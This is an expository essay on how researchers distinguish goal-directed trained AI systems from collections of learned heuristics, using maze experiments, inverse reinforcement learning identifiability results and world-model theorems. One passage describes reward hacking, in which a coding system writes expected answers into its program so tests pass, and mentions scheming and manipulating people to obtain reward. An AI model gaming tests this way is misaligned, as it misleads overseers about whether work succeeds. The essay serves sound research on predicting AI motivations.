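# Telling goals from heuristics in trained AI systems

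## The goal-based and the heuristic account of a trained system

Most modern AI systems learn their behaviour through training instead of following a procedure that someone wrote down. A system may learn, for example, to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. People who watch it tend to say that it wants the cheese. That may be a fair description, since the system may represent reaching the cheese as an outcome and choose its steps because they lead there. Or it may have only a large stock of learned rules that respond to the look of the walls and together produce the route a cheese-seeker would take. The two kinds of system can behave identically within the training distribution, the range of situations met in training, but differently in situations outside it, which are called out-of-distribution. Anyone who has to predict the system's behaviour there needs to know which kind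 it is.

### How reward shapes a policy

Much of the evidence on this question comes from reinforcement learning. The system acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, according to a rule that the designers chose. Training shapes the system's policy, its mapping from observations to actions, usually by adjusting the weights of a neural network. In the widely used policy-gradient methods, actions that led to more reward than usual become more likely in similar situations, and actions that led to less become less likely. The cycle repeats, often for millions of steps.

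Nothing in this cycle examines how the network chose an action, so reaching the cheese earns the same reward whatever computation produced the route. The alignment researcher Alex Turner described one consequence in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. If a system earns reward in training exactly when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, then selecting for reward selects equally strongly for reaching red things, and for whatever else always accompanies reward. A later essay, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, applies the same reasoning to mechanisms. Reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens the computations inside a network according to the behaviour they cause, so very different computations can be equally fit. The reward does not favour one of them over another, but other things may, such as what the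 network had learned before reinforcement learning began, or a bias toward simple or fast solutions.

### The two accounts

On the goal-based account, a system's actions depend on an outcome it represents and on which actions would bring that outcome about. For this to be true, the system must represent the outcome, estimate what its possible actions lead to, and choose differently when either the representation or the estimate changes. The last condition is needed because a maze-solving network could accurately represent where the cheese is without using that information to choose its next step.

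*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses PlaNet, a 2018 agent in which these parts are separate, as an illustration. PlaNet learns a representation of the current state, a model of how actions change the state, and a model of the reward each state brings. Before it acts, it generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted reward, and refines the sequences. If the reward model has learned to recognise some outcome robustly, PlaNet is planning toward that outcome, but it is unclear which representations it learned.

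Most of the policies at issue are model-free: one network turns observations into actions, and no component is labelled "prediction" or "goal". The goal-based account can still apply to them, because *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* requires only that a policy consistently select behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes, and a single network could do that implicitly. How far existing model-free policies do so is an open question, though the paper cites work in which such networks developed planning that carried over to harder problems than those in training.

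*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition of agents that is close to the requirement that actions change when the estimate of consequences changes. Roughly, a system counts as an agent if it would have settled on a different policy had its actions had different effects. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) makes the corresponding point about people. Someone who wants to avoid injury and learns that regular stretching prevents it will start to stretch, because a goal combines with new knowledge to produce new behaviour. Psychologists have also changed the value of the outcome, making a reward worthless and watching whether a rat still goes to get it.

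On the heuristic account, a system's actions come from many learned rules triggered by cues, with no single represented outcome guiding them. Turner gives the example of an imagined system that puts away trash and has the rule that if its trash detector fires near the centre of the visual field, it runs a particular grabbing routine. The system can follow this rule without estimating what grabbing achieves. Training linked the cue to the routine by reinforcing the rule when grabbing led to reward.

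A system can have many such rules, and they can be skilful. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so a flawless player need not look ahead at all. Rules can also be harmful without a goal behind them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that training selects heuristics for their usefulness, and that the useful ones may well include dangerous habits such as acquiring power. Showing that a system runs on heuristics therefore doesn't establish how much damage it could do.

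### Three policies for one maze

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted a maze game in which a mouse earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The game generates a fresh maze each time, but in their training version the cheese always lay in the top-right corner. Consider three policies that such training might produce:

- The cheese policy represents reaching the cheese as its outcome and works out a route there.
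- The corner policy represents reaching the top-right corner as its outcome and works out a route there.
- The up-right policy steps up or right when it can, with learned exceptions, such as backing out of a passage whose visible end is a wall.

The up-right policy relies heavily on its exceptions, since a route to the top right may have to run left or down for long stretches. Because the walls differ from maze to maze, the exceptions must respond to recurring patterns rather than follow a memorised list of moves. With enough such exceptions, the policy solves new mazes of the familiar sort as reliably as the other policies.

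All three then produce the same paths, and in these mazes the match can be exact. The game builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which in its standard form leaves only one route between any two points, so any policy that reaches the cheese without wasted steps has to take that route. More recordings from training would only show the same agreement.

Changing the maze breaks the agreement, and different changes break it in different places.

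| Maze | Cheese policy | Corner policy | Up-right policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Reaches the top-right corner | Same path | Same path |
| Familiar layout, cheese at the lower left | Goes to the lower left | Goes to the top right | Goes to the top right |
| Cheese at the top right, detours that match none of the learned exceptions | Finds the way | Finds the way | Gets stuck or wanders |

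Moving the cheese distinguishes only the cheese policy from the other two, and unfamiliar detours distinguish only the up-right policy. The last row holds only if the cheese and corner policies plan well enough to handle the detours, because a goal-based system with weak planning would get stuck too.

### Which goal, and whether there is a goal

The system pursues different goals under the cheese policy and the corner policy. Reaching the cheese is usually called the intended objective, meaning what the designers rewarded. The corner is called a proxy, meaning a feature that coincided with the intended objective in training but may not elsewhere. The up-right policy differs from both more fundamentally, because a system following it pursues no represented outcome.

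Moving the cheese can show whether a system responds to the cheese or to the corner, but not whether it plans a route to the cheese or follows rules for approaching it. Suppose training had produced a fourth policy, made up of rules for stepping toward the yellow patch when the way is open, with exceptions for walls. In a familiar layout, this policy would follow the cheese to the lower left just as the cheese policy does, so an experimenter could not tell the two apart by that test.

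Much published work is about which goal a system pursues and deliberately leaves open whether it has one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well. This definition does not require any internal representation of a goal, and it allows the same behaviour to be consistent with several goals. By that standard, the up-right policy has the goal of reaching the top-right corner in every maze that it solves. When a mouse in one of these experiments runs past the cheese to the corner, or a character in the game CoinRun runs past a relocated coin to the end of the level, we learn which feature of training the system's behaviour tracks. Such a result does not by itself prove that the system represents an outcome and plans toward it.

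Some methods presuppose that the system has a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal under strong assumptions. One of these is that the agent maximises its utility optimally, which already implies that it has a goal.

### Why the answer matters for prediction

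The choice between the two accounts matters because they lead to different predictions in new situations. In familiar ones, past behaviour is a good guide whichever account is true. To predict what a system will do in a new situation, one has to know whether it is goal-based, in which case its behaviour depends on what would bring about the outcome it pursues, or heuristic, in which case it depends on which of the old cues are present and what they trigger.

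The two accounts predict different results when developers make a system more capable. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers a planner with a faulty idea of what is rewarding. Improving its model of how the world works, which would normally reduce its mistakes, would make it more competent at reaching the wrong outcome. Similarly, a maze policy that aims for the corner misses the cheese more reliably when its route-finding improves. Better route-finding has no such effect on the up-right policy, because that policy has no destination. More training would instead give it more exceptions to its rule.

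*clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on behavioral selection, applies the distinction to reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting flaws in its scoring. Suppose a coding system writes the expected answers directly into its program so that the tests pass. The same hack could come from a coherent drive for reward or from a patchwork of habits that were rewarded in training. A capable system with the drive would have an incentive to seek reward in inventive new ways as they became available, which could include manipulating people. The follow-up argues that a system with only the habits is unlikely to competently pursue highly unprecedented strategies.

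The two accounts also predict different behaviour when tasks are combined. Abel and Ho describe a rat that wants a large cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the large cheese and a small pink one in another. If the rat averages the two routes it has learned, it may go straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. If it combines the goals and then chooses a route, it visits all three. A system that can only blend old behaviours is likely to fail when it first meets familiar tasks together.

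### Where the question comes from

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On his view, if the strategy reliably works on a system, the system has beliefs and desires in the full sense, and no further fact about its internals is needed. Shah and colleagues based their definition of a consistent goal on this idea.

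Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues took nearly the opposite position in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. Behaviour alone cannot establish whether a system has this structure. They note that a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but runs no search; its designer did that. One can always say that a bottle cap maximises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but one learns nothing from this. Their definition is stricter than the goal-based account, which requires neither an explicit objective nor a search. They concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

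They also offered an argument about when training would yield search instead of "highly-tuned heuristics". Let an environment consist of N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a budget P of optimization power, in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates. It can spend the whole budget on tuning responses, or spend f(x) of it on finding an algorithm that applies x bits of search of its own whenever it runs. The power available in each situation is then

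$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this largest. Take invented numbers: a budget of 1,000 bits, and a search routine worth 20 bits that costs 400 to find. With 10 situations, tuned rules alone give 100 bits in each, while search gives 60 + 20 = 80, so rules win. With 100 situations the figures are 10 and 26, and search wins. Greater variety favours search because the search routine works afresh on each situation, while tuning has to divide its effort among all of them. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. They also expect a penalty on computing time to push the other way, toward rules prepared in advance.

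Three years later, Turner's essay disputed the expectation that a trained system will end up pursuing reward itself. He argued that reward is better understood as reinforcing the computations that led to it, so reward for picking up trash strengthens the computations for recognizing trash, seeking it and putting it away. This fits the heuristic account, but Turner does not commit himself to it. He also describes a system that steers intelligently toward a future without the trash and declines to press its own reward button because doing so would change what it cares about. Such a system is goal-based, with a goal other than reward. Turner limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient training.

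With Quintin Pope, Turner extended the idea to people in shard theory. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises it as the view that human values are influences on decisions, formed by past reinforcement and activated by particular contexts. Shard theory has since served as an argument that goals and heuristics differ only in degree. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that a patchwork of context-dependent patterns, reward-seeking and long-term scheming all explain high reward in training equally well. It doubts that a very piecemeal patchwork would last, because whenever the system has no ready-made rule for a training environment but knows what would score well there, reinforcement strengthens whatever more general motivation uses that knowledge. The essay also gives a counterargument, that developers may use only a handful of kinds of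 reward function, in which case one narrow motivation for each could be enough.

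## What training behaviour cannot settle

An observer who sees only the training mazes cannot tell the cheese policy, the corner policy and the up-right policy apart. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning study how general this problem is. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function, the rule that gives out reward, while the inverse problem is to work out from an agent's behaviour which reward function it is maximising. That function plays the role of the agent's goal. Researchers have exact results on how much ambiguity remains even when the observer has unlimited recordings of one environment.

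### The rewards that fit one policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the basic result under conditions that favour the observer. The environment has finitely many states. The observer knows how likely each action is to lead from any state to any other, and also knows what the agent does in every state. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state. The observed policy π is then optimal for R exactly when, for every available action a,

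$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

and this has to hold in every state.

P_π is a table of probabilities whose row for each state shows how likely the agent is to land in each state next if it follows its policy. P_a is the same table for an agent that takes action a instead. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes reward worth less the later it comes. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the reward of that state plus the discounted reward the agent can expect at all later steps if it keeps to its policy. Multiplying these values by P_π gives the average value of the next state when the agent takes its usual action, and multiplying by P_a gives the average value of the next state when it takes a.

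The condition therefore requires that the agent never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy. The current state's reward cancels out of the comparison because the agent receives it whatever it does next. Oh derives this step line by line in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Checking single departures is enough, because if none of them helps, no series of departures does either.

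A small case shows how many rewards can pass. Three states stand in a row, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. The agent has a left-hand and a right-hand button, which move it one state to the left or right, and a press that would take it off the end of the row leaves it where it is. The agent always presses the right-hand button. With γ = 0.9 and rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃, the condition comes down to two inequalities:

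$$r_3 \ge r_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9\,r_3 + 0.1\,r_2 \ge r_1$$

The left inequality means that an agent in state 3 does not gain by stepping back to state 2, and the right one means that an agent in state 1 does not gain by staying there. Rewards of (0, 0, 1) satisfy both. The three states then have values of 8.1, 9 and 10, so moving right always leads to a state with a higher value. Rewards of (0, 0.5, 1) also satisfy them, with values of 8.55, 9.5 and 10. Even an agent with rewards (0, −5, 1) keeps pressing the right-hand button, because the long stay in state 3 makes up for one bad step on the way. If the reward is 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 3, the reward in state 2 can be anything from −9 to 1. A system that presses the right-hand button by reflex behaves in the same way and needs no reward.

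In larger environments, too, many rewards are consistent with the same behaviour. Each comparison in Ng and Russell's condition is a linear inequality, which keeps only the rewards on one side of a flat boundary. The rewards that satisfy every inequality form a region, and any weighted average of two rewards in the region is also in it. The region always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, because every action is optimal under that reward.

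### Harmless and removable ambiguity

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides this ambiguity into two kinds. One, representational unidentifiability, concerns only how the reward is written down. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to the same choices in every possible environment, because subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 turns the first set into the second. The subtraction lowers the value of every state by the same amount and the division shrinks every difference in proportion, so no comparison between actions changes. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in dollars or in cents. Nothing is lost by fixing a convention, such as setting the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1.

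Experimental unidentifiability is the ambiguity left after that. Rewards (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.5, 1) share their lowest and highest values, so no rescaling turns one into the other. Agents with these rewards would act the same in the row of states with its usual buttons, but differently in some other environment.

Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent on a grid of squares with walls, which takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. This behaviour is consistent with only x being rewarding, but also with another square, y, having a smaller reward and the agent passing through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Different walls can show that y is rewarding, and a further arrangement, in which the agent goes to y if x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, shows how rewarding it is. In their simulations with 100 squares, one square had a reward of 10 and five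 had a reward of 1. Even the best of 100 random mazes, on its own, left an average error of more than 5 on the square that the method rated worst. The remedy is to watch the same agent in several environments, and Amin and Singh give a procedure for choosing them.

A more detailed record of behaviour in the same environment does not settle which reward function an agent is pursuing. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that choose better actions more often but take every action some of the time. Even an observer who knows the exact probability of each action in each state cannot identify such an agent's reward function, because for every way of assigning values to the states, there is a reward function that gives the states those values and produces the same probabilities.

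In the row of three states, a separate reward for each button in each state makes six unknown numbers. The policy gives only one independent number per state, the probability of pressing the right-hand button, so three of the six remain undetermined. The observer therefore cannot tell whether the system favours a button because pressing it gives reward now or because it leads to a state that gives reward later.

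Cao and colleagues prove that one can recover an agent's reward, up to an added constant, from its behaviour under two different discount factors or in environments that differ enough in where actions lead. They want the agent's own reward because other rewards that fit its behaviour do not support valid predictions in a changed environment.

### Two trials with three states

The three states become informative once the buttons do something new. Suppose the agent starts in state 1. One button now always moves it to state 2, and the other moves it to state 3 with a probability of 25% and otherwise leaves it in state 1. The trial ends after one press, and the agent collects the reward of the state it is in. If the trial continued, an agent that cared only about state 3 might move to state 2 on the way to state 3, and its choice would no longer show how much it values state 2.

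With rewards (0, 0, 1), the sure move is worth 0 and the gamble 0.25, so the agent gambles. With rewards (0, 0.5, 1), the sure move is worth 0.5 and the gamble still 0.25, so the agent takes the sure move. The reflex presses the right-hand button regardless of what that button does. The experimenter runs the trial once with the gamble on the right-hand button and once with the buttons swapped.

| Candidate | Gamble on the right | Gamble on the left |
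|---|---|---|
| Rewards (0, 0, 1) | Presses right | Presses left |
| Rewards (0, 0.5, 1) | Presses left | Presses right |
| Reflex | Presses right | Presses right |

Each candidate gives a different pair of responses, so the two trials together distinguish all three. One trial cannot, because it has only two possible results. The reflex presses the right-hand button in both trials. The agent that wants only state 3 presses it when the gamble is on the right, and the agent that also values state 2 presses it when the gamble is on the left.

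The trials distinguish these three candidates from each other, but not from every other candidate. Any agent that values state 2 at less than 0.25 on this scale takes the gamble, so rewards of (0, 0.1, 1) produce the same answers as (0, 0, 1). Repeating the offer with other odds, as Amin and Singh do, would narrow down the value. If each button is marked with the number of the state it may lead to, a system that has learned to press the button marked 2 would answer exactly like an agent with rewards (0, 0.5, 1). Swapping the buttons reveals a reflex tied to their position, but not a rule tied to the numbers, because the numbers move with the outcomes.

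The reflex is also hard to describe as pursuing a reward. It presses right both times, so it picks the gamble over the sure move and then the sure move over the gamble. Both choices can be optimal only if the two options have equal expected reward, as they do with rewards of (0, 0.25, 1) or with the same reward everywhere. If the experimenter raises the gamble's chance of success to 50% and the reflex still presses right both times, only the constant reward fits.

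### Competent agents with different beliefs

So far, the observer has known how the environment works and assumed that the agent does too. But a goal-based system acts on its own beliefs about what its actions lead to. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the observer already knows what the agent is trying to maximise, and ask how far the agent's behaviour in one environment determines its choices in another.

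They represent the agent's beliefs as a world model, a set of cause-and-effect relations from which the agent can predict the effects of each decision. They call the agent grounded in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of its decisions there are correct. An agent grounded in its training environment is therefore competent there, but its model is not guaranteed to match reality under conditions it never met.

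Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Each patient's blood pressure is at level 1 or level 0. In training, 40% of patients are at level 1. Treatment A works for all of these patients and B for half of them. Among the other 60%, each treatment works for a third. Overall, A works for 60% of patients and B for 40%, so an AI whose goal is to cure as many patients as possible prescribes A. Doctors now consider using the AI for people who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1.

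The training data still apply to patients who would have been at level 1 anyway. They don't include the remaining 60%'s responses to either treatment at level 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on every probability in the training data but make opposite assumptions about these missing responses.

| Share of patients cured | Treatment A | Treatment B | The AI prescribes |
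|---|---|---|---|
| Training, under both world models | 60% | 40% | A |
| Blood pressure fixed, under one world model | 80% | 20% | A |
| Blood pressure fixed, under the other | 40% | 80% | B |

An AI would have the same training record with either model. More patients of the same kind would not help show which model it has, since both models give the same answers for them too.

The observer can put limits on the AI's preference. Take the share of patients that the AI expects A to cure, minus the share it expects B to cure. The AI prescribes A if this difference is positive. Patients who were already at level 1 make up 40% of the total, and A cures all of them while B cures half, which adds 0.2 to the difference. The other 60% could add anything from −0.6, if the AI believes that B would cure all of them and A none, to 0.6, if it believes the reverse. The difference therefore lies between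 −0.4 and 0.8. This is narrower than the full range of −1 to 1, so the training data do carry some information about the AI's beliefs. But it includes both positive and negative values, so the observer cannot rule out either prescription.

The main theorem in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* gives this limit in general form. In the simple case where the AI sees nothing about the individual patient, the observer can rule out a decision if some alternative's lead over it, among the cases that training covered, is larger than the share of cases that training did not cover. Suppose instead that 90% of patients had been at level 1 and that A's lead among them had come to 0.3. A's lead across all patients would then be at least 0.2, so the observer could be sure that the AI prescribes A. The theorem also shows that whenever the limit does not rule out a decision, two world models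 fit all the data but disagree about whether that decision is best, so no better statistical method could settle the matter.

Predictability falls quickly as the assumptions weaken. If the AI's beliefs about the training environment may be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, the limits fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If instead the AI has learned a proxy for health that agrees with the real measure in at least 90% of the cases where the patient recovers, the limits become −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how the proxy relates to recovery, they drop to −1. They also drop to −1 if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed and the observer doesn't know what. No training record, however long, then rules out any decision.

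An AI's behaviour reveals almost nothing about some of its beliefs, such as whether a patient from one group would have done equally well had he belonged to another. Bellot and colleagues prove that any record of behaviour is consistent both with a belief in perfectly equal treatment and with a belief in a large difference. Decisions alone therefore cannot show whether an AI's intentions are fair in this sense. As with rewards, watching the AI in several environments helps, because each additional environment in which it is competent rules out some possible world models.

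### What competence reveals

Behaviour can reveal much more about an agent that pursues many different goals on request. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal as input and acts to achieve it. The goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then taking a certain action in another, and they can include alternatives. The number of sub-goals in a sequence is its depth. For every goal up to a given depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

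An experimenter can work out how such an agent's environment behaves from the agent's choices. Suppose an action opens a door 30% of the time, but the experimenter doesn't know this. She gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: try the door 100 times and have it open at most 20 times, or try it 100 times and have it open more than 20 times. Each option requires a different first action, so she can see which one the agent has picked. A competent agent picks "more than 20", which is far more likely. If the number is 40, it picks "at most 40". By varying the number, she finds the point where the agent switches, somewhere near 30, and so estimates the probability. She can do this for every action in every state without looking inside the agent.

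Richens and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate of a probability P has an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition probability of P = 0.5, a perfect agent and a depth of 101, the error bound is about 0.07. It rises to 0.1 with a failure rate of one half, and falls to 0.007 at a depth of 10,001 with no failures. So even an agent that often fails must carry accurate information about its environment if it keeps some minimum level of success over very long goals. But Richens and colleagues prove that for agents that only pursue immediate outcomes, even an optimal policy need not contain any information about transition probabilities.

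*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original proof, which covers only agents that never randomise and that see the full state of their environment. The new proof also covers agents that randomise, provided that their failure rate is below one half, and environments that the agent sees only in part. It requires the agent to be competent at far fewer goals, only those that offer a choice between two sequences.

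The demand for competence at every goal is a more serious restriction. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about deterministic agents that act only on the present state and the goal. If such an agent is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 100%, there is some sufficiently long goal on which the agent exceeds that rate. Small shortfalls can compound. For example, an agent that does 99% as well as possible at one sub-goal, and has to repeat it 500 times, does less than 1% as well as possible overall.

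Lu and colleagues therefore require less of the agent. Their test uses goals whose difficulty depends on a single transition probability, the chance that one action in one state leads to one particular next state. If the agent passes, its behaviour determines that probability quite precisely. At a depth of 100, the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.67%, compared with 5.31% under the bound of Richens and colleagues. Deciding which transitions pass requires a trusted value for the real probability, for example from a simulator. There is no guarantee for transitions that fail. Lu and colleagues show that when an agent performs badly, one can always construct a false model of the environment under which the same behaviour would count as competent.

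They tried this on an agent in a maze with 625 states that planned the shortest route through its incomplete model of the maze. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it, the agent often got stuck in loops. The agent was built to plan toward a goal, and the loops came from errors in its model. An observer who saw only the loops could just as well have blamed poor planning or concluded that the agent had no goal.

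Even a perfect model of the training environment would not have made the medical AI predictable. Richens and colleagues set new goals in an unchanged environment, while Bellot and colleagues keep the goal and change the environment. Richens and colleagues point out that handling a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge. If two features always change together, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which causes the other, because its forecasts are the same either way. The direction of causation matters once something sets one of the features directly, as the blood-pressure drug does.

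### Where the theorems assume a goal

Richens and colleagues describe their result as completing a family of methods that includes planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning takes an environment and a goal and produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning takes an environment and a policy and infers a goal. Their own method takes a policy and a goal and recovers the environment. All three either take a goal as input or produce one as output, so none can show that a system has no goal.

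Most of the theorems assume an agent that optimises. Ng and Russell's condition applies to optimal policies, and the medical AI chooses whichever treatment it expects to work best. Bellot and colleagues relax the assumption only enough to let the agent disregard small differences between its options. They add that their world models are meant to track the agent's decisions and make no claim about its cognitive architecture. A system of learned rules might therefore satisfy the assumptions if its choices happened to be consistent with a single model and a single aim. Otherwise, the limits on its behaviour do not apply to it.

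In inverse reinforcement learning, the closest equivalent to the heuristic account is a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal. Amin and Singh's definition of success sets this case aside. It requires a method to recover an agent's reward if that reward is not constant, and accepts any output if it is. They have a good reason for this, because an agent without preferences may happen to behave exactly like an agent with preferences, and no method could then be right about both. But a method applied to the up-right policy in its training mazes may well return a reward that peaks in the top-right corner, with no indication that this reward is fictional. Richens and colleagues make the same complaint about theorems in decision theory that fit beliefs and desires to choices, since it may be possible to fit them even to a policy that picks its actions at random. Unless one restricts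 which reward functions count as goals, the existence of a fit is no evidence of a goal.

The world-model theorem has a weaker premise. Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent succeeds at the goals it receives, not that it is rational. Such an agent meets part of the goal-based account's requirements, because its actions change with the goal and its policy carries information about consequences. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not establish that the agent uses this information to plan. The theorem also does not show what the agent would pursue if nobody gave it a goal, which is usually what people want to know about a trained system.

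A reward function fitted to a system becomes evidence of a goal when it correctly predicts choices that were not used in the fitting. Suppose the two trials with three states suggest rewards of (0, 0.5, 1). The agent should then take the sure move if the gamble offers a 40% chance of state 3, and the gamble if it offers 60%, whichever buttons they are on. A system that always presses the right-hand button will not make that switch, and neither will one that presses the button marked 2, although the latter gave all the right answers before.

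## Scoring the two accounts against the same behaviour

A fitted reward function and a heuristic account can both predict a system's new choices. Researchers have therefore written both accounts as probability models, which assign a probability to every behaviour the system might show. The account that gave the observed behaviour the higher probability gains support. This comparison works only if the goal-based account makes some behaviours improbable, which its unrestricted form does not do.

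### Any behaviour maximises something

Expected utility theory describes an agent that gives each outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest average utility. Coherence arguments support the theory by showing that if an agent departs from it, some other strategy never does worse than the agent's and sometimes does better. Rohin Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that a capable AI system could avoid such losses without pursuing goals, because every behaviour maximises some utility function if the function may depend on the whole history of what the agent observed and did.

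Any policy that never randomises maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which each action is the one the policy would have taken, and 0 to every other history. The policy always gets 1, the most any policy can get. A robot that only twitches its arms in a fixed order maximises a function of this kind. Excluding constant rewards, as Amin and Singh do, does not rule out this function, because it is not constant and a robot that twitched in another order would get 0.

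*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues against Shah's conclusion. But their dispute is about what advanced AI systems will tend to become, so the construction remains a problem for anyone testing an existing system.

The essay *a simple toy coherence theorem* explains why a goal-based account can fit any behaviour. If rewards can arrive at every step, any policy is optimal for some set of them, because each action it takes can be rewarded heavily enough to outweigh everything later. This doesn't work if only the final state has value. Suppose a mouse ends up at the cheese from one starting square and at the corner from another, and could have reached either place both times. Its behaviour can then be optimal only if it values the two equally. A testable goal-based account therefore has to name outcomes in the world, such as squares of a maze, and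 leave out the system's own actions.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A device description gives the mapping from inputs to outputs directly, and an agent description gives the function the system optimises. These correspond roughly to the heuristic and goal-based accounts.

Each account covers many candidates, since there are many possible sets of rules and many possible goals. It therefore becomes a mixture, a weighted average of the probabilities that its candidates give to the observed behaviour. Langosco and colleagues, who adopted the method, write τ for a trajectory (the record of where the system went and what it did), R for a reward function and d for a device, meaning a fixed policy:

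$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R \eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\,p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d \eta_{\text{dev}}(d)\,p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)$$

The weights η are priors, which express how plausible each candidate was before anyone watched the system. They add up to 1 within each account, so an account with many candidates has to spread its weight thinly. Orseau and colleagues give each account as a whole a prior probability of one half. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of an agent in light of the behaviour:

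$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

For a device, p(τ | d) is the probability that the fixed policy produces the trajectory. For an agent, one also needs a model of how a system with a given goal behaves, including its mistakes. Langosco and colleagues mention a popular choice, in which p(τ | R) is proportional to exp(R(τ)) and R(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory. Each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory 2.7 times as probable, so the result depends on the scale chosen for the reward. If reaching the cheese is worth 1, a path that reaches it is 2.7 times as probable as one that misses it, but if the cheese is worth 10, it is about 22,000 times as probable.

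The published scores of Langosco and colleagues rest on a different model, which they took from Orseau and colleagues. The agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move otherwise. Nobody knows ε, so the method averages over all values from 0 to 1. Suppose there are four possible moves and exactly one is best at each step. A trajectory of T steps with m mistakes then has the probability

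$$\frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{m}^{-1}\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^m$$

Ten steps without a mistake have a probability of 1/11, and ten steps with two mistakes at given points have a probability of 1/4,455. A random mover produces any particular series of ten steps with a probability of about one in a million, so an agent that makes occasional mistakes is still easy to tell apart from a random one.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on an object that moves through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The balloons are the only candidate goals. A device's next move depends only on its last move and the kind of cell ahead, with one rule for each combination, so there are more than 100 trillion possible sets of rules. The scores are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so lower is better and a difference of 1 corresponds to a factor of 2.7 in probability.

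| Behaviour | Agent | Device |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 11.3 | 18.2 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 72.0 | 83.5 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 45.6 | 20.1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 144.1 | 141.6 |

An object that moves slowly to a balloon still counts as an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. If an object turns whenever it meets a wall, that single rule predicts its path more simply than a desire to avoid walls does.

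The method can only rank the two accounts, not reject both. For the random walk, it gives a 92% probability of a device, even though a model that assigns each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 scores 138.6, better than both mixtures.

A verdict of "agent" also doesn't show what mechanism produces the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays at a high level even without searching ahead. The network can be described as a device, by a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, or as an agent that wants to win at Go. The agent description is far shorter, even though the network only reacts to the board. The method therefore tests whether a goal predicts behaviour with a short description, and a system made of learned rules can pass that test.

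### Four scripted behaviours

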